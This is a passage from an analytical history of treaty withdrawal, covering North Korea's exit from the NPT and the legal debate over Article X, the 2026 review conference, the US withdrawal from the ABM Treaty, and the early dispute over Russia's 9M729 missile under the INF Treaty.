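| Uranium enrichment | Suspected | North Korea denied it, then announced a program years later |

Du Preez and Potter gave the estimate of one or two weapons but added that there was no public proof. North Korea unloaded the reactor again in 2005, and analysts thought this fuel could yield enough plutonium for another one to three weapons. In February 2005 it declared that it had nuclear weapons, and on 9 October 2006 it tested one.

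North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, 20 years and 10 months after joining the treaty. If its withdrawal took effect in April 2003, it was a party for the first 17 years and 4 months of that period, or about five-sixths. That share overstates the work done inside the treaty, because the program stood still during the freeze. Excluding the freeze, the share is nearly three-quarters. While a party, North Korea ran the reactor, built most of the reprocessing plant, separated its first plutonium and unloaded the fuel that it would reprocess after leaving.

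The breakout time is harder to determine. Outside experts disagree on whether North Korea decided to build a bomb in the 1970s or much later, and it may have kept its options open for years. If it decided in December 2002, when it ended the freeze, it took 26 months to announce that it had a weapon and 46 to test one. Either way, the three months' notice covered only a small part of that time. The inspectors had left before the notice period began, so the other parties had to guess what was happening inside the plant during those three months.

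Much of this preparation was legal. Governments have usually read the NPT as letting a party produce plutonium or enrich uranium as long as it declares the material, accepts inspections and makes no weapons. North Korea broke the rules by hiding plutonium and refusing inspectors access. A more patient government could build the same reactor and plant openly, store the plutonium under IAEA supervision, and withdraw under the supreme-interest clause when only the last steps toward a weapon remained.

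The safeguards worked to some extent. Inspectors found the discrepancy within months of their first visit, ten years before North Korea left, and during the freeze they could confirm that the plants at Yongbyon were idle. But they lacked a government or council willing to act on their reports.

### The Security Council in 2003 and 2006

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003 for breaking its safeguards agreement. The permanent members then consulted for several weeks. On 8 April China delayed a statement criticizing North Korea, arguing that it would "complicate" diplomacy. The Council met in private on 9 April, the last day of the notice period, and its president told reporters that the members had "expressed their concern".

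China preferred negotiations and, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could veto any resolution. Russia also objected to the Council's involvement. The United States had helped put the matter on the agenda but did not press for action. Du Preez and Potter also mention the Council's quarrel over the invasion of Iraq, which had begun in March, and North Korea's warning that it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war. Pakistan, then an elected member, had never joined the NPT, and some reports linked it to North Korea's missile and enrichment work.

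China had some reason for its preference. It hosted talks in 2003 that soon included North and South Korea, the United States, Japan and Russia, and at those talks in September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. The agreement broke down almost immediately over the light-water reactors and American action against a bank in Macao that held North Korean money. By then, as the International Peace Institute points out, North Korea could seek concessions in exchange for returning to the treaty.

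The Council acted only after the test, adopting Resolution 1718 on 14 October 2006 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace and allows the Council to give binding orders. The Council condemned the test and imposed sanctions, including embargoes on certain goods. It demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and act as the NPT requires of its parties. The wording left unclear whether North Korea was still a party, because "retract" suggests that the withdrawal may never have taken effect and "return" suggests that it had. The Council avoided that legal question by imposing the treaty's duties on its own authority.

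The Council issued that order three and a half years after the notice period ended, in response to a nuclear test rather than the withdrawal. It kept tightening the sanctions until 2017. North Korea tested more nuclear weapons and built intercontinental missiles.

### A party or not

Treaty conferences have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. At the 2005 review conference, the first after the withdrawal, the chair set North Korea's nameplate aside, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a party and discarding it would have implied that the withdrawal was valid. UN documents kept North Korea on the list of parties with a note that its status was uncertain. The UN's current figure of 191 parties also includes North Korea. It counts every UN member state except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which never joined, plus two non-members, the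 Holy See and Palestine.

Governments have practical reasons to leave open whether North Korea has withdrawn. The International Peace Institute explains that if North Korea came back, the parties would prefer to have no withdrawal on record that others could cite as a precedent. If they accept the withdrawal, they must either punish a country for using a right that Article X gives it or do nothing, which suggests that a state may prepare a weapons program inside the treaty and then leave. They would also have to acknowledge a new kind of nuclear power, a state that had promised never to become one.

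The dispute over whether North Korea validly withdrew leaves it unclear what would make a future withdrawal valid. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the 2026 review conference, describes North Korea as a party that "claims to have exited" and reports that other parties do not regard the withdrawal as legally valid under Article X. Many lawyers think the withdrawal was valid.

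### Is the right to leave conditional?

George Bunn negotiated the NPT for the United States and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. In their 2005 article, they argue that Article X gives states a qualified right to withdraw, and that the other parties and the Security Council may judge whether a state's reasons are good enough.

The best evidence for the view that withdrawal is not wholly at a party's discretion is that the negotiators added two duties to the withdrawal clause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, to notify the Security Council and to give reasons. Brazil objected in February 1968 that the Council's business was peace and security, not "participating in the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that getting the reasons directly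 from the departing state would help the Council do its job. Egypt had already said in 1966 that withdrawal should not lie within a party's "absolute discretionary power". Brazil wanted more grounds for leaving but found little support.

Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that North Korea's reasons did not meet the treaty's test for withdrawal. North Korea had not withdrawn over the many earlier military exercises in South Korea, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the South in 1991. They add that a complaint about biased inspectors is unrelated to the treaty's subject matter. North Korea could not rely on the "axis of evil" or preemptive strikes either, because it claimed to be completing its 1993 notice, which did not mention them.

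The point about the inspectors is weak. The NPT itself requires safeguards, so a complaint about how the IAEA carries them out clearly concerns the treaty's subject matter, whether or not the complaint was honest. The argument about the 2003 letter also works only if North Korea is held to its theory that one day's notice was enough. Most governments treated the letter as a fresh notice. On that reading, it contained its own reasons, and fear of an American attack is at least closer to what the drafters meant by supreme interests.

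Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, takes the opposite view in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner 2012). He argues that the words "decides" and "regards" leave every element of the test to the departing state. Other governments and the Security Council may criticize its judgment but cannot overrule it. The one limit is good faith, which he takes to mean sincerity and the absence of pretext. In support, he cites many scholars and a 2007 working paper in which the United States accepted that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal" on the ground that the reasons are frivolous.

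Joyner does not think that a faulty notice keeps a state in the treaty either. He follows the Japanese international lawyer Masahiko Asada, who compared the notice requirement with the UN Charter's rule that states must report acts of self-defense to the Security Council. States often fail to report, but nobody concludes that their acts were therefore not self-defense. On this view, a state that gives too little notice or fails to notify some parties owes reparation in theory but has still withdrawn. Asada found it most persuasive that North Korea ceased to be a party on 10 April 2003.

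Both sides cite Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who served on his country's delegation in Geneva and later wrote the standard history of the negotiations. Joyner quotes his conclusion that the existence of extraordinary events "is left completely to the decision of the withdrawing party". Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, quote a passage a few pages later, in which Shaker wrote that the Security Council should be able to examine the grounds for withdrawal and might find a threat to the peace that justified sanctions. The two passages are consistent because the state decides whether its supreme interests are in danger, while the Council decides whether the withdrawal threatens the peace.

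Joyner's reading fits the wording of the clause better, because Bunn and Timerbaev have to infer from the duty to inform the Security Council that the Council may rule on what it is told. The Council's power to act comes from the UN Charter. Bunn himself and John Rhinelander, a former State Department lawyer, call the Charter the Council's "basic source of authority". The Council could order a state to keep to the NPT's terms even if Article X did not require notice to the Council, and in 2006 it did something close to that.

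North Korea is a poor example of good faith, though. It told the other parties in January 2003 that it would make no nuclear weapons, and in February 2005 it announced that it had them. If good faith excludes pretext, its withdrawal might fail even Joyner's test, although there is nobody to apply that test.

The choice between the readings matters most for North Korea's present obligations. If the right is conditional and North Korea did not meet the conditions, it is still a party. Its possession of nuclear weapons is then a continuing violation of the NPT, its safeguards agreement still requires it to admit inspectors, and the other parties could respond to a material breach. If Joyner is right, North Korea is responsible under the NPT only for what it did before April 2003, and its duty to disarm comes from Security Council resolutions.

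If the right to withdraw is conditional, governments could reject the next departing state's notice and go on treating that state as bound. That might help them justify their own sanctions or refuse nuclear supplies. But it would not get inspectors back into the state's nuclear plants without the state's consent, the use of force, or a Security Council order that the state obeyed. Any permanent member could veto such an order whether or not the right is conditional.

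### Proposals to tighten the exit

Nobody seriously proposed rewriting Article X. Governments feared that if they opened one article to amendment, other states would demand changes elsewhere and the whole treaty might collapse. Instead, they looked for ways to make withdrawal less useful.

In 2004 Germany proposed that a state should have no right to leave while it was breaking the treaty, or while others alleged that it was. Germany also wanted everything a state had obtained through membership to stay under safeguards and in peaceful use after the state left. France proposed that a departing state be required to stop using supplied materials and equipment and return them to the supplier. In 2005 the European Union combined these ideas in a common position. Japan suggested that supplier countries write into their contracts a right to take back what they had supplied. A panel appointed by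 the UN Secretary-General recommended that any notice of withdrawal prompt an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty.

Bunn and Rhinelander urged the 2005 review conference to recommend a Security Council resolution stating in advance how the Council would respond to withdrawals. The Council would examine every withdrawal for signs that the state meant to make weapons, refuse to accept one from a state in violation, and forbid the use of material or plants acquired during membership. They could point to a 1992 Council statement that called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace. The United States wanted the Council to meet promptly after any notice of withdrawal but, according to Bunn and Timerbaev, it also told the conference that withdrawal remained a "sovereign right". The conference ended without agreement on any substantive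 point, so it adopted none of these proposals.

A rule requiring the return of equipment would have taken little from North Korea. As Bunn and Rhinelander explain, it had copied the Yongbyon reactor from a British design that was already public, and the uranium probably came mostly from its own mines. Soviet experts had trained its scientists long before it joined the NPT, and the rule could not have undone that training. Such a rule would do more against a state that runs imported reactors on imported fuel.

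Germany's idea of lasting safeguards would reach further, since it covers know-how as well as equipment. But the usual safeguards agreement under the NPT ends when the state leaves the treaty. An older type of agreement covers particular plants and materials and does not depend on the NPT. A state could sign one in advance, to take effect on the day it withdrew. Inspectors would then still have a right to visit, but this would not guarantee them access, since North Korea expelled inspectors while its safeguards agreement was in force.

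The Security Council took up part of this program in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the reasons given, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it leaves. It only "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of material and equipment and "urged" states to make lasting safeguards a condition of export, so neither measure is binding. Despite the promise to address withdrawals without delay, a permanent member could still veto the Council's response.

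Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, wanted the Security Council to set rules for withdrawal before the next case arose, so that members would vote without knowing which ally or rival the rules would affect. In a January 2020 paper, he accepted that nobody could deny parties the right to withdraw, but proposed a binding resolution that would apply to all countries. It would give the IAEA wider inspection powers in any state that had broken its safeguards agreement, put sensitive plants under safeguards that would continue after withdrawal, and ban the use of safeguarded material for weapons after withdrawal. The Council would also declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal was a threat to international peace. In a milder version, the declaration would cover only notices from states that the IAEA had already found in violation.

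Christopher Ford, who was responsible for nonproliferation at the State Department until January 2021, doubts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the Security Council's members would agree to measures that deter withdrawal. He argues that Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States, and would not want to make leaving hard for North Korea or Iran. Ford is a former American official, but his reading of their motives fits how the Council behaved in 2003. Many non-aligned states object for a different reason. They regard the NPT as a bargain in which the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, and they see any added penalty for leaving as a way of holding the states without nuclear weapons to their side of it.

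Ford has some sympathy for the exit clause. He thinks it unfair to change the terms after states have joined, and he imagines an abandoned US ally, facing invasion by Russia or China, that could truthfully invoke its supreme interests. In support, he cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which he takes to have found their use lawful when a state's survival is at stake. The court actually said it could not decide that question. Ford's argument does not depend on the opinion, though, and it shows the problem with Goldschmidt's stronger version, which would treat the desperate ally and the cheat alike. The milder version, limited to proven violators, largely avoids this problem.

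Ford expects no help from the Security Council, so he wants like-minded governments to act without it. They would pass laws that automatically sanction any violator that withdraws, include in every nuclear supply contract a right to demand the return of what they supplied, and insist on safeguards that remain in force after withdrawal. They could do this without Russian or Chinese consent, but a departing state could still turn to suppliers outside the group.

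### The 2026 review conference

Governments were still discussing withdrawal in the 2020s. In 2024 eleven of them, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, submitted a paper to a preparatory meeting. The paper, the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), covered "discouraging withdrawal" and other subjects. The United Nations (2026) listed "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty" among the issues for the review conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. One of the conference's three main committees discussed the right of withdrawal when it went through the first draft of the final document, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

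The conference adopted no final document, so the parties reached no agreement on withdrawal. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the breakdown largely to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.

The first draft at the 2026 NPT Review Conference expressed concern that North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles undermined the effort to stop the spread of such arms. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, removed that sentence in the first revision. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada pushed to keep some mention of the country. Russia objected that "this issue is closed", and Iran supported Russia, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). The last draft did not mention North Korea at all. *2026 NPT Review Conference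 Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also traces the omission to Russian objections.

South Korea's delegate said he deeply regretted that the document did not convey "even a simple message" about the North. Russia had voted for Resolution 1718 in 2006, when the whole Council demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031.

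## The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002

The United States left the ABM Treaty under the same supreme-interest formula seven months before North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It followed the procedure, giving Russia the required six months' notice, stating its reasons, and withdrawing when the six months ended. It said openly that it wanted to build a national defense against long-range missiles, which the treaty forbade.

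### What the treaty banned

An ABM system is meant to destroy the warheads of long-range missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty (1972) lists the parts of such a system as interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that serve them. Article I barred each side from building an ABM defense of its whole territory or providing a base for one. Article III allowed each side to protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a silo field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut down its interceptors there in 1976 after a few months of operation.

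Article V of the treaty barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side could still develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges with up to 15 launchers. The United States used this allowance in the 1990s to develop the interceptor that it later put in Alaska.

The two governments relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check each other's compliance. Satellites can photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied once a component left the laboratory for field testing, and that the limits of verification were an important reason for drawing the line there.

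The negotiators also had to deal with technologies that did not yet exist. In *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they undertook to discuss specific limits if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" appeared. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 was to use such systems, including lasers in space. In October 1985 his administration adopted a "broad" interpretation under which the treaty allowed tests of them, even though Article V banned testing in space. This interpretation would have let the United States test weapons forbidden under the older reading without giving notice of withdrawal or stating any extraordinary events. Penney (2002) points out in *Is that Legal?* that every earlier administration had read the treaty differently. The Soviet government, American allies and members of Congress objected, and the Clinton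 administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

### Why limits on defense were thought to steady deterrence

Each superpower deterred a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate after one. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and loses 900 in a surprise attack. It can still retaliate with 100, which should be enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker has 100 good interceptors, that retaliation may fail, even though the same interceptors could do little against all 1,000 warheads. Even a modest missile defense therefore favors whoever strikes first, as both governments would know in a crisis.

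A country facing a missile shield would probably build more missiles to get through it, and its rival would then want more interceptors. When the Nixon administration sent the treaty to Congress, the State Department explained that limits on defenses would help curb this competition in offensive arms. Critics replied that it was wrong for a government to deliberately leave its people exposed. By the 1990s they also doubted that fear of retaliation would restrain a government like North Korea's.

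### The event that Washington named in 1972

Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration and a supreme-interest clause. The accompanying agreement on offensive missiles was only an interim one, and Washington wanted a fuller treaty to follow. On 9 May 1972, 17 days before the signing, Smith told the Soviet delegation that if the two sides did not conclude the fuller treaty within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", and this would be a basis for withdrawal. The statement was unilateral, so the Soviet Union did not have to agree to it.

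Five years passed without a fuller treaty. The two governments signed one, SALT II, in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. No president withdrew from the ABM Treaty over the delay. As with the Chinese test of 1964, the event that the negotiators had discussed took place and both superpowers stayed in the treaty. When the United States later withdrew, it cited events in other countries.

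### The talks of 2001

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration planned a national missile defense that would have exceeded the treaty's limits. It asked Russia to modify the treaty, and Russia refused any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

President George W. Bush wanted to remove the treaty's limits altogether. At his first summit with Vladimir Putin, in Slovenia in June 2001, he urged Russia to agree to set the treaty aside. Putin refused and called the treaty the "cornerstone of the modern architecture of international security", the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. American officials then proposed that both countries withdraw together. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* quotes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying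 that they had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to do so. Like Japan in 1934, the United States wanted its partner to share the responsibility for ending the treaty. Ending it by consent would also have made the withdrawal clause unnecessary.

Putin told the Financial Times in December that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that "nothing specific was given to us" (the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*). The two governments' accounts are consistent, because Russia refused to discuss looser limits when Clinton asked for them, and Bush wanted no limits by the time Putin was willing to discuss them.

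The United States complied with the treaty while talks continued. In October 2001 Rumsfeld postponed missile tests that might have violated it. At a summit in Washington and Texas in November, Bush promised to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. NTI's *Bush-Putin Summit* treats this promise and the meeting's friendly tone as ways of softening the coming withdrawal. It also cites Russian press reports that Putin learned the date of the announcement at the summit. According to Boese, Bush telephoned him on 7 December.

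### The notice of 13 December and its reasons

In its notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States justified its withdrawal by citing changes since 1972. It said that a number of states and "non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some of them had "recently" shown they were prepared to use such weapons against the United States. It also said that a number of states were developing long-range missiles. The notice named no country and gave no dates.

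The first difficulty is whether slow developments over three decades count as "events". The notice did not mention, for example, North Korea's launch of a rocket over Japan in August 1998. Still, Smith had said in 1972 that five years without an agreement could be grounds for withdrawal. The United States had therefore read the word broadly from the start and had told the Soviet Union so before the signing.

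The long-range missile programs clearly related to the treaty's subject matter, but the terrorists did not. Bush argued in his announcement that the attacks of 11 September had shown the danger, but the attackers had used airliners, which an ABM system cannot stop. On 1 May 2001, four months before the attacks, he had already called for moving beyond the treaty, so the attacks cannot have been the original reason. Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of the defense committee in the Russian parliament, thought that success in Afghanistan had prompted the decision and saw no true strategic necessity for it (Mereu 2001).

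Article XV requires that events already "have jeopardized" the departing state's supreme interests. In 2001 no hostile state outside Russia and China had a missile that could reach the United States with a nuclear warhead, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the country. Putin said that neither terrorists nor "rogue states" had such missiles or were likely ever to have them. North Korea proved him wrong about the future when it tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017. The Bush administration in effect treated a forecast as an event. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording, but it is understandable, because a defense takes years to build and a government that waited for the danger to arrive before giving notice would be too late.

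Senator Joseph Biden doubted that these threats met the treaty's test, but he told reporters that the point would make a "nice legal argument" and was unlikely to stop the president. Nobody outside the United States could have ruled on it either, because the superpowers' arms agreements did not, and in principle could not, provide for an impartial body to settle disputes, according to *The ABM Treaty* (2001), an article on the treaty in international law. Putin did not contest the legal right to withdraw. In a statement that Lavrov sent to the UN (*Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*, 2001), Putin acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances and called the decision "mistaken".

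If good faith means sincerity, as Joyner argues, Bush met that standard more easily than North Korea did a year later. He had said publicly for months that he wanted to leave the treaty to build missile defenses, and he left for that reason.

In giving notice, the administration also abandoned the argument, popular with some Republicans, that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. A lapsed treaty would not have required withdrawal. The United States sent copies of the notice to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia, although the 1997 agreement that would have made them parties had never entered into force.

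### Who may decide under American law

The American Constitution gives the Senate a say in making treaties but does not mention leaving them. In December 1978 President Carter announced, without asking the Senate or Congress as a whole, that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the trial court ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

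In December 1979 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should leave alone. Justice Powell thought it too early to rule, because Congress had not formally opposed the president. Only Justice Brennan reached the merits, and he sided with Carter on the narrow ground that a president may decide which government of China to recognize.

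On 15 November 2001, four weeks before the notice, the Justice Department advised the White House, which had asked for its opinion, that the president could suspend the articles of the ABM Treaty that blocked missile tests while the treaty remained in force, with or without Russia's agreement. The memorandum, *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Delahunty, 2001), which Delahunty wrote with his colleague John Yoo, starts from the clause that gives the president the executive power. It treats the Senate's consent to treaties as a narrow exception and assigns every treaty power that the Constitution leaves unmentioned to the president, including the power to end a treaty. It argues that a president who can end a treaty can also suspend part of it, and that he has this authority whether or not the suspension would break international law.

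The last two steps hold only within American law. Article XV allowed the United States to leave on six months' notice, but no article allowed it to stop observing Article V while holding Russia to the rest, and Russia had committed no breach that would justify this. Suspending Article V alone, which Delahunty called the less drastic step, would therefore have been unlawful internationally. The administration chose to withdraw. In January 2009 the same office of the Justice Department disowned the memorandum's claim that a president may suspend treaties at will.

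On 11 June 2002, two days before the treaty ended, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 30 other members of the House sued Bush. They argued, as Goldwater had, that the president needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or of both houses to withdraw (Boese 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). A federal judge dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December 2002, six months after the United States had left the treaty. He held that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, and that the case also raised a political question that courts could not decide.

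Congress did act as a body over the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which 34 countries let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. A party could leave on six months' notice without citing extraordinary events. In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to inform it at least 120 days before giving notice. President Trump signed the law but objected that it intruded on his exclusive authority in foreign affairs. On 22 May 2020 his administration gave notice without the 120-day delay, citing Russian violations such as limits on flights over Kaliningrad. The Justice Department declared the requirement unconstitutional that September, and the United States left on 22 November.

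If the administration had notified Congress in May and then waited, the exit could not have taken effect before March 2021, when Biden, who had criticized it, was president. He did not rejoin the treaty after taking office, and Russia left in December 2021, so the delay might have changed nothing. But Trump had still disregarded Congress's attempt to slow a withdrawal by a few months.

Taheran (2023), in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination*, argues that Congress can limit the president's power to leave treaties and that the Supreme Court should hear a case if the president defies Congress. Early presidents usually sought or received congressional approval to end a treaty, and the practice of withdrawing without it developed only gradually. *Goldwater* does not settle the matter, because Congress had not passed a law against Carter's decision. In December 2023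 Congress passed a stronger law on NATO, which forbids the president to withdraw without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

Congress has no comparable general rule for arms control treaties. In practice, the president has decided whether American supreme interests were in danger. A lawsuit is unlikely to end within a six-month notice period.

### Russia's response

Russia had warned in 2001 that an American withdrawal could bring down more than 30 other agreements. When the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, Russia's foreign minister called the withdrawal a "fait accompli" and spoke of minimizing the damage. The defense minister described American missile defenses as "virtual", which may partly explain Russia's calm response. Putin also wanted better relations with Washington. On 24 May, he and Bush had signed a treaty committing each country to the reductions that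 Bush had promised in November.

On 14 June 2002 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls this more symbolic than substantive, because the treaty had never taken effect and Russia had made it conditional on the ABM Treaty two years earlier. The loss looks larger in hindsight. Bellona (2002) noted at the time that Russia's land-based missiles were now free of START II's limits, and from 2010 Russia deployed the Yars, a new land-based missile with several warheads.

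In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Avangard, a hypersonic glider that maneuvers to evade interceptors. Russia put Avangard into service in December 2019 and announced successful tests of the other two in October 2025.

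Putin had reasons to exaggerate the connection between the American withdrawal and Russia's new weapons, since a response to American behavior is easier to defend than an arms buildup. Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders like Avangard in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's missile defense program. The interceptors the United States built also did not threaten Russia's deterrent, which had well over 1,000 deployed warheads. But Russian planners had to allow for later American systems, and after 2002 no treaty limited their size. The 1972 treaty was intended to prevent this kind of competition between missile defenses and offensive weapons.

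Biden had predicted in September 2001 that China would also respond to American defenses by enlarging its arsenal. China did so on a large scale from about 2020. Its officials have long complained about missile defense, but rivalry with the United States over Taiwan and other issues would probably have encouraged a buildup anyway.

### The interceptors

Two days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon broke ground for six interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, which it planned to finish by September 2004. It installed the first interceptor in July 2004, 31 months after the notice of withdrawal. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The treaty would have allowed up to 100 at a single site, but it prohibited a site in Alaska and a defense of the whole country at any size.

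These interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests between 1999 and December 2023, by the usual count. Engineers knew roughly when and from where the targets would come, information an enemy would not provide. The Pentagon had spent about $40 billion on the system by 2017, when it first tested an interceptor against a target as fast as an intercontinental missile.

The military would fire several interceptors at each incoming missile. If each had a 57 percent chance of a hit and the failures were independent, four would stop a missile about 97 percent of the time. The 44 interceptors would then be enough for 11 missiles, with a chance of nearly one in three that at least one missile got through. The real odds could be much worse, because a design flaw would affect all the interceptors at once, and an enemy could add decoys.

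In 2001 Bush had spoken of "effective defenses" against terrorists and rogue states. The United States now has a limited defense against North Korea, which may have more missiles than the system can handle, and no protection against the likely forms of terrorist attack. The other technologies that Article V had banned produced mixed results. The Pentagon canceled a laser carried by a Boeing 747, but in November 2020 a Navy ship shot down an intercontinental-range target, a test that the treaty would have prohibited. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a far larger shield, later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space.

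### Was it worth leaving?

Supporters of the exit could point to North Korea's missiles, which can now reach the United States. Without withdrawal, the treaty would have barred a defense against them unless Russia agreed to amend it, which it had refused to do when Clinton asked. Relations with Russia did not collapse in 2002, and the two countries went on reducing their deployed warheads under the treaties of 2002 and 2010. Withdrawing openly with full notice was also more honest than Reagan's attempt to get around the treaty's ban by reinterpreting the text.

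Opponents of withdrawal argued that the treaty blocked nothing the Pentagon needed yet. Senator Jack Reed said on the day of the withdrawal that the technologies it prohibited were "mere concepts that are years away". Boese lists few immediate gains, chiefly a test in August 2002 of whether a ship's radar could track long-range missiles. Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked in December 2001 why other countries should keep their agreements if the United States did not. He overstated his case, since the treaty gave the United States the right to withdraw, but governments do learn from one another how few consequences withdrawal can have.

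The critics' arguments about timing were stronger than their arguments about the need for defenses. Since the treaty required only six months' notice and the first interceptor was 31 months away, the United States could probably have stayed in the treaty until late 2003 and used the time to test Putin's claim that he would accept amendments. It would have had to postpone the radar tests and perhaps argue with Russia about whether the silos in Alaska were really a test site.

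## The end of the INF Treaty, 2018–2019, and Russia's suspensions

The United States did not accuse Russia of a violation when it left the ABM Treaty, but it gave a Russian violation as its reason for leaving the INF Treaty in 2019. That is close to the case Harriman had in mind when he drafted the first supreme-interest clause in 1963. Russia denied the violation and stopped carrying out the treaty on the same day as the United States. Russia had already suspended its part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 without using the exit article, and it did the same with New START in 2023.

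### What the treaty eliminated

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometers. It could hit most NATO countries in Europe but not the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes the resulting fear that an American president might not risk American cities to defend European ones, and that Moscow could therefore threaten the allies separately. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries, and to negotiate with Moscow at the same time.

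The negotiations ended in December 1987 with a treaty that barred both sides from possessing, producing or flight-testing any ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the two sides had three years after the treaty took effect to destroy the missiles and their launchers. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

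The treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lapsed in 2001. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, the treaty allowed each side up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of at most 185. After 2001, the two governments relied on satellites and other intelligence. They could raise complaints in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that could discuss disputes but not decide them.

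### The 9M729

American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to press reports, and began to mention it to members of Congress in late 2011. The Obama administration raised it with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department first said publicly that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile of prohibited range. It did not name the missile or publish any evidence. Christopher Ford, then at the National Security Council, identified the missile in November 2017 as the 9M729 (CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*).

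*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gave the fullest public account a year later. Coats said that Russia had probably begun to develop the 9M729 missile in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished testing it by 2015. Russia exploited a treaty exception that let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. It first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile of forbidden range. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile.

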